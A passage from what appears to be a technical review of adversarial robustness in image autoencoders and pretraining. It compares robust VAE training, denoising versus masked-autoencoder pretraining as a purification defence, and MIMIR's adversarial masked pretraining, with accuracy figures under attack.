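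On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the AVAE's robustness varied by task. At a limit of 0.1, its accuracy fell from 97.9 to 85.2% for baldness, from 95.4 to 68.9% for eyeglasses and from 77.7 to 3.6% for smiling. Baldness is a poor test because about 98% of the faces are not bald. A classifier that always predicted "not bald" would match the AVAE's clean accuracy, and no attack could change its predictions. About half of the people in CelebA are smiling, so a classifier must use the image to do well on that task, and there the AVAE offered almost no protection.

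In *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022) generate perturbations during training with a one-step attack, which takes little compute. For each picture, they look for the perturbation that moves its code furthest. The loss then makes the clean and perturbed codes follow the same mixture of Gaussians, which rules out a constant code. It also makes each perturbed code vary together with its clean counterpart.

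The accuracy of a classifier trained on the resulting codes of house numbers fell from 70.96% on clean pictures to 59.20% under attack. It fell from 61.70% to 25.63% with an ordinary VAE, and from 62.36% to 44.40% with a smooth encoder. Each perturbation was chosen to move a picture's code towards that of another picture, without using the classifier. An attack aimed directly at the classifier's answer would probably have lowered accuracy further, so these figures are not worst-case accuracies.

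### Noise-based pretraining as a defence

You and colleagues changed MAE's task from filling in masked patches to removing Gaussian noise from the whole picture. Following Kong and Zhang's argument about masking, they reason that this should make the encoder's features insensitive to noise. They also kept the decoder after pretraining and used it as a defence:

1. Add strong random noise to the test picture, enough to swamp any adversarial perturbation.
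2. Restore the picture with the pretrained encoder and decoder.
3. Classify the restored picture with a separate network, fine-tuned on pictures that went through the same two steps.

The comparison method was adversarial training, which attacks each training picture and teaches the network to classify the result correctly. All networks were ViT-Base, and the attacks could change each pixel by at most 4/255. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks. The noise level σ is on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

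| Pretraining and defence | Clean (%) | One step (%) | Ten steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, no defence | 83.05 | 28.29 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| MAE, mask and restore | 44.96 | 36.38 | 11.58 | 2.58 |
| Denoising, no defence | 82.58 | 31.66 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Denoising, add noise (σ = 70) and restore | 78.68 | 53.66 | 34.61 | 23.24 |
| Denoising, add noise (σ = 140) and restore | 70.69 | 53.12 | 39.82 | 33.70 |
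| No pretraining, adversarial training | 56.97 | 39.89 | 24.25 | 19.50 |
| MAE, adversarial training | 69.67 | 51.80 | 39.65 | 34.56 |

Pretraining on noise gave almost no protection by itself. The features may be less sensitive to random noise, but multi-step attacks could still find harmful perturbations. Nearly all the benefit came from restoring the picture before classification, so the defence cleans the classifier's input but leaves its encoder as vulnerable as before. The same approach failed with MAE because masking three quarters of a picture destroys too much of it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) also uses a masked autoencoder to clean attacked pictures before classification.

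Raising the noise level σ removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, so it increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy. Users can change σ without retraining, which adversarial training does not allow. They can do so only because You and colleagues varied the noise level during pretraining. Models pretrained at a single level restored pictures well only near that level.

The defence may look stronger than it is, because it draws new noise for every picture, which makes the gradients harder for an attacker to use. At σ = 70, accuracy was 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under the ten-step attack, and a longer search might lower it further. You et al. also acknowledge that newer forms of adversarial training are more robust than their method.

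Masked pretraining helped when adversarial training followed it, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.50% to 34.56%. This difference is exaggerated because the network without pretraining had only 20 epochs to learn everything. The benefit has been inconsistent elsewhere. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks pretrained with SimMIM on a larger version of ImageNet were about as robust after adversarial training as networks trained from scratch.

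Xu and colleagues therefore build the attack into masked pretraining. They hide 75% of each picture's patches and perturb the visible ones to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. The network learns to restore the clean picture from these perturbed patches. A second loss term penalizes the mutual information between the perturbed input and its code, which is the amount of information the code carries about that input. After fine-tuning, the method improved accuracy on clean and attacked pictures on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, and withstood attacks designed against it.
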